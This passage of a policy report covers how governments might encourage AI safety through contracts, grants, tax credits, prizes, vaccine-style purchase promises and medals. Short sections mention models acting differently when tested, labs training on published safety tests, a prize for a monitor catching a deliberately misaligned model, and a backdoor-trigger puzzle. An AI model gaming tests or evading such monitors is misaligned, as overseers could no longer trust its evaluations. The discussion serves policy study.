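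### Which conditions AI meets

A requirement spreads most easily when officials can test for it, the government is a large customer, and suppliers make one product for everyone. No case except perhaps Commercial Crew met all three conditions, and even there officials could not test the main numerical requirement. Still, the conditions help explain why some requirements achieved more than others.

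Some AI safety requirements can be tested. An evaluator can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, much as an engineer can measure the force of a steering column on a dummy's chest. But unlike a steering column, a model might behave differently because it is being tested. A limit on the chance of a catastrophe would have the same problem as NASA's 1 in 270, and the estimate would rest on less engineering experience. The LEED results also suggest that officials should set a minimum for each serious risk, because some labs would otherwise make up for weak security with good documentation.

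The government is a small customer for the largest labs, so the AI market is more like the market for cars than the markets for buildings or spacecraft. If the comparison holds, purchasing terms alone will do little to change the whole market, but they could give legislators a set of tests that companies have already shown they can pass. Car makers stopped bidding when the government paid too little, and a lab with a $1 contract could do the same.

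Purchasing could still help create a market for auditors. Labs have little reason to prepare for detailed independent audits while there are few qualified auditors, and auditors have little reason to build expertise without clients. This resembles the deadlock between developers and architects. Brundage and colleagues recommend that government contracts require audits, which would guarantee auditors some work and let them serve private customers too. The effect might be weaker than in construction, because there are only a few frontier labs to audit.

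AI differs from the earlier cases mainly because suppliers can vary the product more easily. GM had little reason to design a separate steering column for a few thousand government cars. A lab can change a model's instructions for one customer with little effort, and some labs even offer a separate model. In 2025, Anthropic announced models for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. A federal requirement may therefore change only the federal version.

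Officials could reduce this problem by testing the underlying model without the instructions and filters added for the government, and by requiring the lab to use the same safety training in its commercial version. Other customers benefit more easily from security against theft, because a lab that stores its models on one protected system protects them for everyone.

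## Safety conditions on public money and computing in the US and the EU

Governments also give out money and computing power for AI without buying anything for themselves, and they nearly always attach terms. Most of these terms have little to do with how dangerous a model is. A ban on equipment from distrusted suppliers is a security condition, a rule about consent from research subjects is an ethics condition, and a requirement that the recipient be European is industrial policy. Very few schemes in the EU or the US have a safety condition, such as a requirement that the recipient test a model for dangerous abilities or monitor how it behaves.

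### Europe's grants and supercomputers

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has about €93bn to spend between 2021 and 2027 across every field of science. Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment, which covers whether an AI system could discriminate against people, influence their decisions or form part of a weapon. Independent experts then review the proposals that raise serious issues. They can approve a project, approve it on conditions such as appointing an ethics adviser, or advise against funding it. If a grant holder breaks the ethics rules, the European Commission can reduce the grant, suspend it or end it.

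Horizon Europe has reviewers and penalties, but its system developed around medical and social research. Its closest equivalent to a safety condition is a requirement in the application form that anyone developing AI show that the system will be technically robust and will cope with failures. Reviewers judge this from a written plan, usually before the system exists. Official guidance on the ethics clause is also recent. The *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), the Commission's commentary on its standard contract, is the first edition to include notes on ethics and values.

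The EU also gives away time on the supercomputers of EuroHPC, a body it runs with member states and other European countries. In 2024 the EU created "AI Factories", which offer companies and researchers access to these machines and technical help. The EU pays up to half the cost of each new machine and gets at most half of the machine's computing time. The Council of the EU's 2024 regulation on AI Factories allows access only for proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values, but doesn't define those words.

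The European Parliament's amendments, as summarised by Parltrack, would have set more detailed access criteria, based on an existing method called Ethics by Design, and used Horizon Europe's ethics reviewers. The governments' text left this out and required EuroHPC's governing board to set the conditions.

Users get computing time free and have few obligations in return. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, they generally agree to acknowledge the computers in their publications, contribute to publicity events and submit a final report. Individual calls can add conditions. EuroHPC assesses applications for its largest allocations twice a month. At that speed a reviewer can reject a bad plan, but someone would have to test the finished model to find out whether it was dangerous.

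### A European frontier model

In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC opened a competition to train a European frontier model with at least 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) says that entrants had to be established and controlled in the EU, comply with the AI Act, and release the model's weights (the files needed to run it).

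The AI Act condition is the most relevant to safety, and its requirements depend on the size of the training run. If EuroHPC's machines had 60,000 AI processors between them, the winner would get 1,500 for a year. If these were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of their top speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, even if the model is open. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

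The winner would have to do all of this even without the competition, so the condition probably adds little. It does give EuroHPC a quicker penalty than a fine, because it could stop the winner's computing time, but this would work only during training. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall them. A sensible version of the prize would make release depend on tests for dangerous abilities.

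In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) covers openness, Europe's technological independence and support for all 24 official EU languages, but doesn't mention any safety test.

The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* describes a 24-month contest run by Germany's federal innovation agency to build up to three frontier labs, with up to €1bn in later funding. On its *Next Frontier AI* page, the agency, SPRIND, asks for approaches that could "fundamentally surpass the capabilities of today's systems". These new labs would find it hard to refuse a safety condition, since SPRIND may be their main source of money.

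The EU's largest computing projects, the planned AI gigafactories, have stricter terms, but these are about ownership and security. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes a majority-ownership rule for the gigafactory consortia and a ban on "high-risk vendors" in their supply chains. The EU can buy computing time worth up to 17% of a gigafactory's capital cost, under the plan in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). It will pass this time on to start-ups, which gives it another chance to set safety terms.

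### Chips, federal land and research computing in the US

The main American scheme for public research computing is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for computing time, models and data. The first call favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI, so the pilot supported some safety research, but it didn't require other users to follow any particular safety practice. The foundation can suspend or end an award if a researcher breaks its general terms.

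Frontier labs and their suppliers mostly donate to NAIRR rather than draw on it, so the government can hardly influence them by threatening to withdraw access. Nvidia pledged $30m of technology, Microsoft $20m of computing credits, and OpenAI up to $1m of credits for research on safety and society.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39bn for semiconductor factories. Recipients can't substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years or use the awards to buy back their own shares. Those getting more than $150m also had to plan childcare for their workers. The Commerce Department can reclaim the whole award if a company breaks the limits on China. The terms cover security and industrial policy, but not the AI models that run on the chips.

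A government can later drop even strict terms. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned $8.9bn of planned support for Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. As part of the deal, it dropped the repayment and profit-sharing terms on $2.2bn that Intel had already received.

President Biden came closest to imposing a safety condition on frontier labs. In January 2025, in his last week in office, he ordered the defence and energy departments to find federal land that companies could lease for AI data centres. The order required the companies to pay for construction, bring new clean power and buy some American-made chips. They also had to protect their models against theft and help assess the national-security risks of models they developed there. The departments would have written these duties into the leases, so a company that ignored them would have risked losing its site.

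Trump revoked the order that July, before anyone could have built a data centre and trained a model under it. The order he replaced it with offers federal land, faster permits, loans, grants and tax incentives to large projects, such as those with at least $500m of investment, but sets no conditions on the models.

### Money to discourage state rules

On the same day, the US administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which proposes funding conditions that could reduce safety regulation. It says agencies with discretionary AI funding should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The plan says states may still pass "prudent laws" but doesn't explain how an agency would recognise one.

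Trump made the threat more specific in December 2025. In an executive order, he told the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, and other agencies to look for grants they could restrict in a similar way. The broadband programme had $42bn, and roughly half was left after states had planned their networks. Even so, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that month, and Illinois passed its audit law the following summer. Other states may have been more cautious, but this would be hard to find out because there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

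Federal money can also push states towards stricter safety laws. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold 5%, and later 10%, of some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Every state had complied by 1988. The rule was written into law, easy to check and clear about the amount at stake, unlike an agency's judgement about a state's regulatory climate.

The Action Plan supports safety research directly. It calls for a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, run by the defence research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, but gives no budget for it. The plan also proposes testbeds and regular meetings on evaluation methods. Funding university researchers who would otherwise have no money probably produces more new safety work per dollar than funding a rich lab.

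### Small sums beside the labs' own

The public schemes are tiny compared with what the leading companies spend. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour each, 1,500 AI processors would cost about $33m for a year. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent about $91bn on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, or about $33m every three hours. In 2023 a federal task force recommended $2.6bn for NAIRR over six years, an average of less than two days of Alphabet's 2025 capital spending per year.

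A condition on these sums can't influence Google or OpenAI, which don't need the money, but it could influence a European start-up or a university team. New labs' models also need safety checks, and good habits may be easier to establish while a lab is small. For the next few years, however, the most dangerous models will probably come from companies that don't apply for this money.

The leading American labs benefit from public money through the tax system. Companies can deduct the cost of domestic research immediately and claim an ordinary research credit for doing more of it. Labs get both of them whether their research makes a model more capable or safer, so the benefits give labs no reason to shift staff or chips towards safety.

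### A tax credit for safety research

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, and their proposal is meant to change that balance. In a review of an early draft, the tax scholar Narotzki lists the kinds of spending that would qualify, including alignment research, tests of how well models resist attack, interpretability, and training staff in secure design.

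A developer whose system caused foreseeable harm would pay a tax surcharge, and the penalties would fund independent research and better safety tests. Taking back credits after a serious safety failure could give a lab a new reason to hide it, so the law would need to treat honest reporting more leniently than concealment.

*AI Security Tax Incentives*, by Haykel, describes a rival plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Developers would get a 25% tax credit if they spent more on qualifying research than in the previous year, published their findings, and kept a public plan for handling dangerous abilities. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, would enforce the terms with advice from technical agencies.

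Because the benefit requires a lab to spend more each year, a lab that spent $40m last year would get about $10m if it spent one dollar more this year, and nothing if it spent one dollar less. A fast-growing lab would meet this requirement anyway. Haykel's calculation of the benefit is also confusing. In his example, $40m of research produces a $10m "tax-exempt portion" of income. Exempting $10m from the 21% federal corporate tax saves only $2.1m, about 5% of the research bill, while a true 25% credit would save the full $10m.

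Labs that make a loss owe no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit would be worth nothing to them until they had profits. Haykel suggests the government could pay them the credit in cash or let them sell it. That seems necessary, because a lab that is rushing and careless about safety may well be losing money.

A credit would be small beside a leading lab's research budget. If a lab spent $10bn on capabilities and $200m on safety, a 25% credit on the safety spending would be worth $50m. Arbel replies that labs don't lack money, and that the credit should change how a research director assigns the next team or group of chips. This is a better argument, since $50m is a lot to a safety team with a $200m budget. The earlier calculations of what a credit buys also apply here, and much of the $50m would reward work the lab had already planned.

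### OpenAI's promised 20%

Arbel's main example of the problem is OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that amount. Managers repeatedly rejected the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned.

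Five sources said the team's access to chips got worse after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but another said the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team published one paper, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the shortage prevented more ambitious work.

Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The phrase "secured to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 300 a year later, 5 units a year would have been only 1.7% of the new total, and 20 units less than 7%. OpenAI could have kept its promise, even on the generous reading of 20% a year, and still devoted a shrinking share of its computing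 power to the problem.

Kahn's reporting suggests that the team lacked influence inside the company as well as computing power. Sutskever, the co-founder who helped lead it, was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, and he stopped directing the work after the fight over Altman. A tax credit might have given the team another argument, but when chips are scarce, a saving that appears in the company's tax return months later may not sway the manager who assigns them.

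A government could enforce a company's promise of computing time for its safety team by making it a condition of funding. The condition would have to state the number of processor-hours the team gets each quarter, how that number grows with the company's total, and who may inspect the records. Computing clusters normally log which jobs ran and for how long, so an auditor could check most of this. Deciding whether the jobs were really safety work would be harder.

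### Telling safety work from capability work

Some of the most useful safety research also makes models better products. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a model more than 100 times larger. The method helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A safety credit in 2021 could reasonably have covered this work, but it would also have subsidised the race between AI labs.

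Haykel's list of qualifying research makes the problem worse by including "effective human-AI interaction paradigms", which could describe almost any improvement to a chatbot's interface. According to Narotzki, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would address the problem by starting with broad categories that officials can verify, then refining them as the field matures, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

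Tax officials would have trouble policing such categories. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu studied a Chinese tax cut for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that about a quarter of the reported increase in research spending was relabelled administrative costs. A lab could similarly relabel the salaries of engineers who work on both safety and capabilities.

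A narrower credit would waste less money. It could cover tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, protection of model weights, and monitoring of the AI agents a lab uses internally. An auditor can recognise this work, and most of it does little to improve a product. But such a credit would miss new ideas, including some of the alignment research that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel most want to encourage. Grants to outside researchers may be a better way to fund new ideas.

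Extra spending may also fail to produce results. *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?*, a 2025 review from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, found that tax policies for research raise spending but seem to have much smaller effects on innovation. The gap could be larger for AI safety, because a lab can't learn from the market whether its safety research has worked.

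### What the rare-disease credit achieved

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encourages companies to develop drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The Act originally refunded half the cost of clinical trials through a tax credit, but Congress reduced this to a quarter starting in 2018. If a company succeeds, the Act also bars competitors from selling the same drug for the same disease for seven years.

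Companies had brought about ten such drugs to market in the decade before the Act. By the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted 882 approvals for 392 rare diseases, according to Fermaglich and Miller's *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions targeted by orphan drug designations and approvals* (2023). The credit can't explain the whole increase, because biotechnology advanced enormously over the same 40 years and the period without competition may be worth more to a company than the credit.

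Yin's *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008) offers better evidence. It found that the Orphan Drug Act led to a large and lasting increase in new trials for the more common rare diseases, but had a much weaker effect for the rarest. Yin concluded that a tax credit works better when the research can lead to worthwhile sales. That is discouraging for AI, since preventing a catastrophe that might never happen earns a lab very little. A credit may do more for reliability, which customers will pay for and labs already have reasons to improve.

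Drug companies also learned to fit profitable products into the scheme. A 2017 Kaiser Health News investigation found more than 70 orphan drugs that the FDA had first approved for common conditions, including the cholesterol drug Crestor. Some of these later uses helped patients with rare diseases, so not all of them were abuse. But the definition of an orphan drug is far clearer than any definition of safety research. Officials can estimate how many people have a disease, and the FDA checks that the drug works before anyone can sell it.

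### What the health-record payments achieved

In 2009 Congress offered doctors and hospitals money to replace paper records with electronic ones. A doctor could get up to $44,000 from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and hospitals could get millions. To qualify, they had to use certified software and show "meaningful use", such as sending prescriptions electronically. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to those that didn't comply. The government paid more than $35bn in all.

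*HITECH Act Drove Large Gains In Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals that could get the payments with others, such as psychiatric hospitals, that couldn't. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by about 3 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14 afterwards. Among the ineligible hospitals, growth rose from almost nothing to about 3 points a year. The programme therefore seems to have added nearly 8 points a year, although the approaching penalties probably contributed.

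The effect on patients was slower and less certain. Classen and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, used a test in which hospital staff enter dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients. The average system caught 54% of the problems in 2009 and 66% in 2018. Hospitals using the same vendor's software could get very different scores, partly because each set up its own warnings.

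*Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time To Mature* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) found that hospitals with more electronic functions had slightly higher death rates when the study period began in 2008, but that these rates fell as the systems matured. Adding new functions was also associated with lower death rates, mainly in small and non-teaching hospitals. These results are encouraging, but hospitals that install better software may also be improving in other ways.

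The payments were large compared with the cost of the software, and officials could see whether a hospital had installed it. Labs would need a much bigger credit to feel the same pressure, and they have no standard product to install. Even if a programme got every lab to adopt a safety practice, the early results might be poor, because labs would have to learn to use it well.

In 2017 the software company eClinicalWorks paid $155m, without admitting liability, to settle the Justice Department's claims that it had cheated to get its software certified. The software was supposed to look up any drug code in a standard database, but the department said the company had instead typed in the 16 codes it knew the certification test would use. An AI lab could do much the same by training its model on the questions in a published safety test, so an agency paying for good results would have to keep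 some of its questions secret and replace them often.

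## Prizes, advance purchase promises and public honours

Grants and tax credits pay for research before anyone knows whether it will work. A government can also wait for a result and then reward it. A prize goes to whoever achieves something the rules define in advance. In an advance purchase promise, the government guarantees to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or that nobody makes in large enough quantities, if it meets a set standard. An honour, such as a medal, rewards the recipient mainly with reputation.

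Prizes, advance purchase promises and public honours all leave much of the risk of failure with the people doing the work. A team that must spend $5m to compete for a $10m prize needs a better than even chance of winning for the prize money alone to justify entering. A university group may be unable to raise the $5m, so some prizes also pay teams along the way.

### A prize for repairing software

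DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Competitors had to build a system that could find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Banks, hospitals and utilities depend on such software. Prизes totalled $30.5m, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. Seven of the 42 teams in the August 2024 semifinal won $2m each and advanced to the final a year later, where the top three won $4m, $3m and $1.5m.

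For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. They gave each team $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models, then let the systems run alone for about 143 hours. A system earned one or two points for proving a flaw was real with an input that made a program crash or misbehave, and three to six points for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Faster answers scored more. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score, but gently enough that teams could still experiment. A team that was right half the time lost only 6% of its score.

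Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal they had found 37% and fixed 25%. The prize can't explain all of this improvement, because commercial language models also improved during the year. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had fixed 12. Woeste reports that engineers reproduced 27 issues, but the software's maintainers didn't consider all of them security problems.

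DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, such as a proof or a patch. The seven teams, which were all hunting for the same flaws, spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws, planted or real, that DARPA initially counted as fixed. A single system would probably have cost less per flaw.

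The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, mostly because its system kept running while the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at a university on the winning team, also tried standard tools on the planted flaws under ideal conditions, and each tool solved about half. They concluded that a system that applied these tools reliably would have finished in the top three. The prize therefore rewarded careful engineering at least as much as new ideas, which is reasonable if the aim is usable software.

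### What happened to the tools

All seven teams published their code, but more than half a year later Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the competition's cloud set-up, which the organisers shut down after the final. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues were promoting their own software as a solution, but it seemed to work. They used it to run the winning system without the cloud and found 10 new flaws in eight projects.

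DARPA had partly anticipated the problem. After the final, it offered the teams another $1.4m to find and fix flaws in important software, capped at $10,000 per project, and tracked how they worked with each project's maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 on top of the original prizes, or $10,000 a flaw.

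Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to use the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, while others were interested but couldn't get permission. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, had more success working with the US health department on flaws in medical devices.

The challenge led to real repairs that made some software safer. It did not test whether a prize can change a frontier lab's own safety practices, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part by donating computing credits. We also don't know how long the tools would have taken to appear without the prize. Anthropic has since built a model, Claude Mythos, that finds serious flaws, although the finalists say their own systems are much cheaper to run.

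### Which safety problems suit a prize

Oscar Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that a prize works best when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily check an answer, and publicity will attract extra effort. The drawbacks are that competitors keep early results to themselves and repeat each other's work. If the rules are badly written, people will also find ways to win without solving the problem.

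By these criteria, Delaney thinks the best candidate is compute verification, meaning ways to check what AI chips are being used for. Suppose two countries agree to stop training more powerful models. Each will want proof that the other's data centres are only running existing models. A government could offer a prize for a device that lets a data centre run models but not train them. Judges could install the device and try to train a model anyway. They might miss a weakness that a determined government would find, but they would know what to test.

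A prize for AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if the model is misaligned, is harder to specify. Delaney suggests a prize for a monitor, built from a weaker model, that catches harmful actions by a stronger model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. The monitor would have to reach a minimum reliability within a fixed computing budget.

The rules would also need to limit false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every action would catch every attack. If a lab's AI agents take a million harmless actions a day and the monitor flags 1% of them, staff will have 10,000 false alarms to check each day. A workable rule might require the monitor to catch 95% of attacks and flag no more than 0.1% of harmless actions. The judges would also have to keep the attacks used in the test secret.

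Some interpretability problems also suit prizes. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. They could judge entries easily because they had put the trigger there themselves. But researchers in this field change methods quickly, and Delaney warns that a prize for a particular technique could be out of date within a year.

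Delaney doubts that anyone could write precise rules for a prize for solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Judges would have to decide whose intentions counted when people disagreed. They would also need a test that a model couldn't pass just by detecting that it was being tested. A method that worked on today's models might also fail on more capable future ones.

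Even software repair, where the goal is much clearer, is hard to judge automatically. Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, write patches for the planted flaws. Experts read the 53 patches that passed every automatic check and found that 20 were wrong. One patch in these tests stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours at their edges. The tool used a model from early 2025, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two newer models on six complex flaws in 2026 and found that they rarely produced a complete fix without side effects (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*).

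A panel of experts could judge an alignment prize instead. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable only if a diverse panel is highly confident that someone has solved alignment. He thinks a single large prize is probably a mistake, because progress is likely to come in many small steps. It would also be hard for a team to raise money based on what a panel might think in ten years. Annual prizes for the best safety paper would be easier to run, but they would take up experts' time and could encourage researchers to write what the judges already like.

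### Grants for questions without a finish line

When a government can't define the result it wants, it can pay good researchers to look for one. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to do this. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Neither question would work as the rules of a prize, but experts can judge whether a proposal is a promising approach to it.

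The first round of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded over £27m to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1m (*The Alignment Project*). Researchers could also get computing time and advice from the institute's scientists. More than 800 applicants competed for the money (Griffin 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, and the other backers include Anthropic and Microsoft (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

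These grants suit people who couldn't afford to work for years in the hope of a prize, and they let researchers publish failures that might help others. The government pays whether or not the work succeeds, so the value of the grants depends heavily on how well the experts choose what to fund. The first grants were announced in February 2026, so it is too early to judge them by their results.

In February the government promised a second round of the project that summer, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty is unfortunate because universities can't easily build a research team around funding that may not be renewed.

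### Medals for ploughs and reapers

Some of the best statistical evidence on prizes comes from English farming. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers a century of contests run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the society made 1,986 awards. Its judges tested reapers on working farms during the harvest and measured the force needed to pull each plough. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. A year later they awarded it to an improved version of one of the rejected machines.

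Between 1856 and 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery in a fixed order, so the timing didn't depend on what inventors were doing. Without a fixed order, the society might have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy, and a simple comparison could exaggerate their effect. During the rotation, each additional gold medal on offer was associated with 12% to 16% more patents for that type of machinery. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%. Over the full century, the effect on patents was not statistically significant.

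The prizes could also have drawn inventors away from other useful work. The working paper found no significant sign of this, but Brunt and colleagues (2012) conclude in the published version that such switching explains part of the increase.

Medals probably did more than cash awards because they were an excellent way to advertise machines to farmers. The average cash award was only about a third of the price of one winning machine. An AI safety medal might likewise encourage labs to make their models reliable, which customers care about, but do less to encourage them to protect unreleased models from theft.

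However, *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand awards by the Royal Society of Arts, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually patented them and ignored the prizes. This may matter less for safety research that nobody can sell, but a lab that finds a way to make its product more reliable might keep the method secret and forgo the prize.

### A guaranteed market for vaccines

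In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Drug companies were reluctant to build factories to supply these countries because, once a factory exists, buyers can push the price down until the company cannot recover its investment. The donors therefore fixed the terms before any factories were built.

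They expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that committed to supplying 30 million a year, 15% of the total, would get 15% of the fund, or $225m. The fund paid this as a bonus on the company's early doses, and in return the company could charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to supplying 30 million doses a year. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) estimates that the vaccines have saved 700,000 lives.

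Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They make a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international organisation, Gavi, bought for poor countries without an advance promise. Coverage in those countries caught up with the global average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. The result is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two vaccines.

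Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an independent evaluation, concluded that the scheme increased supply and sped up vaccination but had "very little influence" on research and development. Both vaccines were already in late-stage development when the donors chose pneumococcal disease. By March 2015, Gavi had also spent about $1.2bn of its other funds on the vaccines, more than had come from the promise.

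Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, combined promises to buy with money for development. In 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95bn for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. It paid Moderna both to develop a vaccine and to supply it. Both companies' vaccines were in use by that December. The government also promised up to $1.2bn to AstraZeneca, whose vaccine American regulators never authorised, so it was sensible to back several companies.

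Arbel cites the programme as a precedent for using government purchasing power to encourage AI safety. But the vaccine makers had a clear target, since regulators had said a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases in a large trial. They could also expect enormous demand from other countries. Developers of safety methods for frontier models have no such target and cannot expect such demand.

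An advance promise seems better suited to AI safety hardware. A government could promise to buy 10,000 of the devices that stop a data centre from training models, at a fixed price, if a prototype passes its tests. This would work only if companies believed that the next government would keep the promise. President Biden's order on AI data centres lasted only six months, so a presidential announcement would not be enough. The vaccine donors had the World Bank manage their money, and a government could similarly put the funds where it could not easily withdraw them.

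### The Baldrige award's 820-to-1 return

Congress created the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award in 1987 to encourage better management in American companies. Winners get no cash. Arbel bases his proposed safety medal on it and cites an estimate, commissioned by the government agency that runs the award, that its benefits were about 820 times its costs. (He also cites a scheme that recognises safe workplaces.)

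The 820-to-1 estimate comes from a survey of organisations that had applied for the award. Applicants probably already cared about quality, and many would have improved without the award, so the estimate probably suffers from selection bias. If 99% of the measured gains would have happened anyway, the true return is about 8 to 1, which is still excellent. If 99.9% would have happened anyway, the award cost more than it was worth. A survey can't reliably tell these cases apart, so the estimate is poor evidence for a similar medal in AI.

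The award's judges also assessed how companies were managed, and good management doesn't guarantee good results. Wallace, a Texas pipe distributor, won in 1990 and filed for bankruptcy about two years later.

A lab can't consistently fake the technical skill needed to top a public ranking, which is why Arbel argues that prestige is hard to fake. But a lab can also train its model for the tests behind the ranking. A presidential medal would also be open to favouritism, which an independent jury would help prevent. After the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, for example, it would be hard to trust the same officials to judge the company's safety research fairly.

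### Getting labs to use the winning method

A prize may produce a good safety method that no lab uses. Suppose a university team wins $5m for a monitor that catches dangerous actions by AI agents, and using it adds 5% to the computing cost of running those agents. A lab that spends $1bn a year on running its agents would pay another $50m a year to use the monitor, and the prize would not cover any of that because it went to the university.

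A prize can remove some smaller obstacles to adoption. DARPA made the finalists publish their systems, so nobody has to pay for a licence. Arbel suggests letting labs patent safety methods but requiring them to license the patents to everyone at modest rates. This would give labs a better reason to invent and share such methods, though the fees would make adoption a little more expensive. For methods that come from a prize, free publication seems better because the government has already paid the inventor.

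The organisers could also hold back part of the money until somebody uses the method. The vaccine fund similarly paid for doses that countries had agreed to take, and DARPA's extra $1.4m rewarded repairs to real software. For the monitor, a government might pay $2m for passing the test and another $3m once two frontier labs had used it for a year. But the inventors can't make a lab adopt their method, and a lab that knew they needed its agreement could demand a share of the prize. It would often be simpler to pay the labs to use the method, or to require it in government contracts once the competition has shown that it works.

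## Voluntary pledges, official signals and the threat of law

Governments collect many voluntary pledges partly because pledges cost them almost nothing, unlike contracts, grants and prizes. The White House obtained promises from AI companies in 2023 and 2026, and Britain and South Korea obtained others in 2024. A company that breaks such a promise usually faces no set penalty, so the promise has to affect its behaviour in some other way.

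### How a signal can change what a lab does

A pledge can help labs coordinate. Suppose two labs would each spend an extra month testing a model if the other did too, but neither will delay alone. If both publicly promise to do the tests, each has some reason to expect that the other will. A government can also make it safer for labs to talk to each other. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that labs may break antitrust law if they share safety information directly, so they need a go-between.

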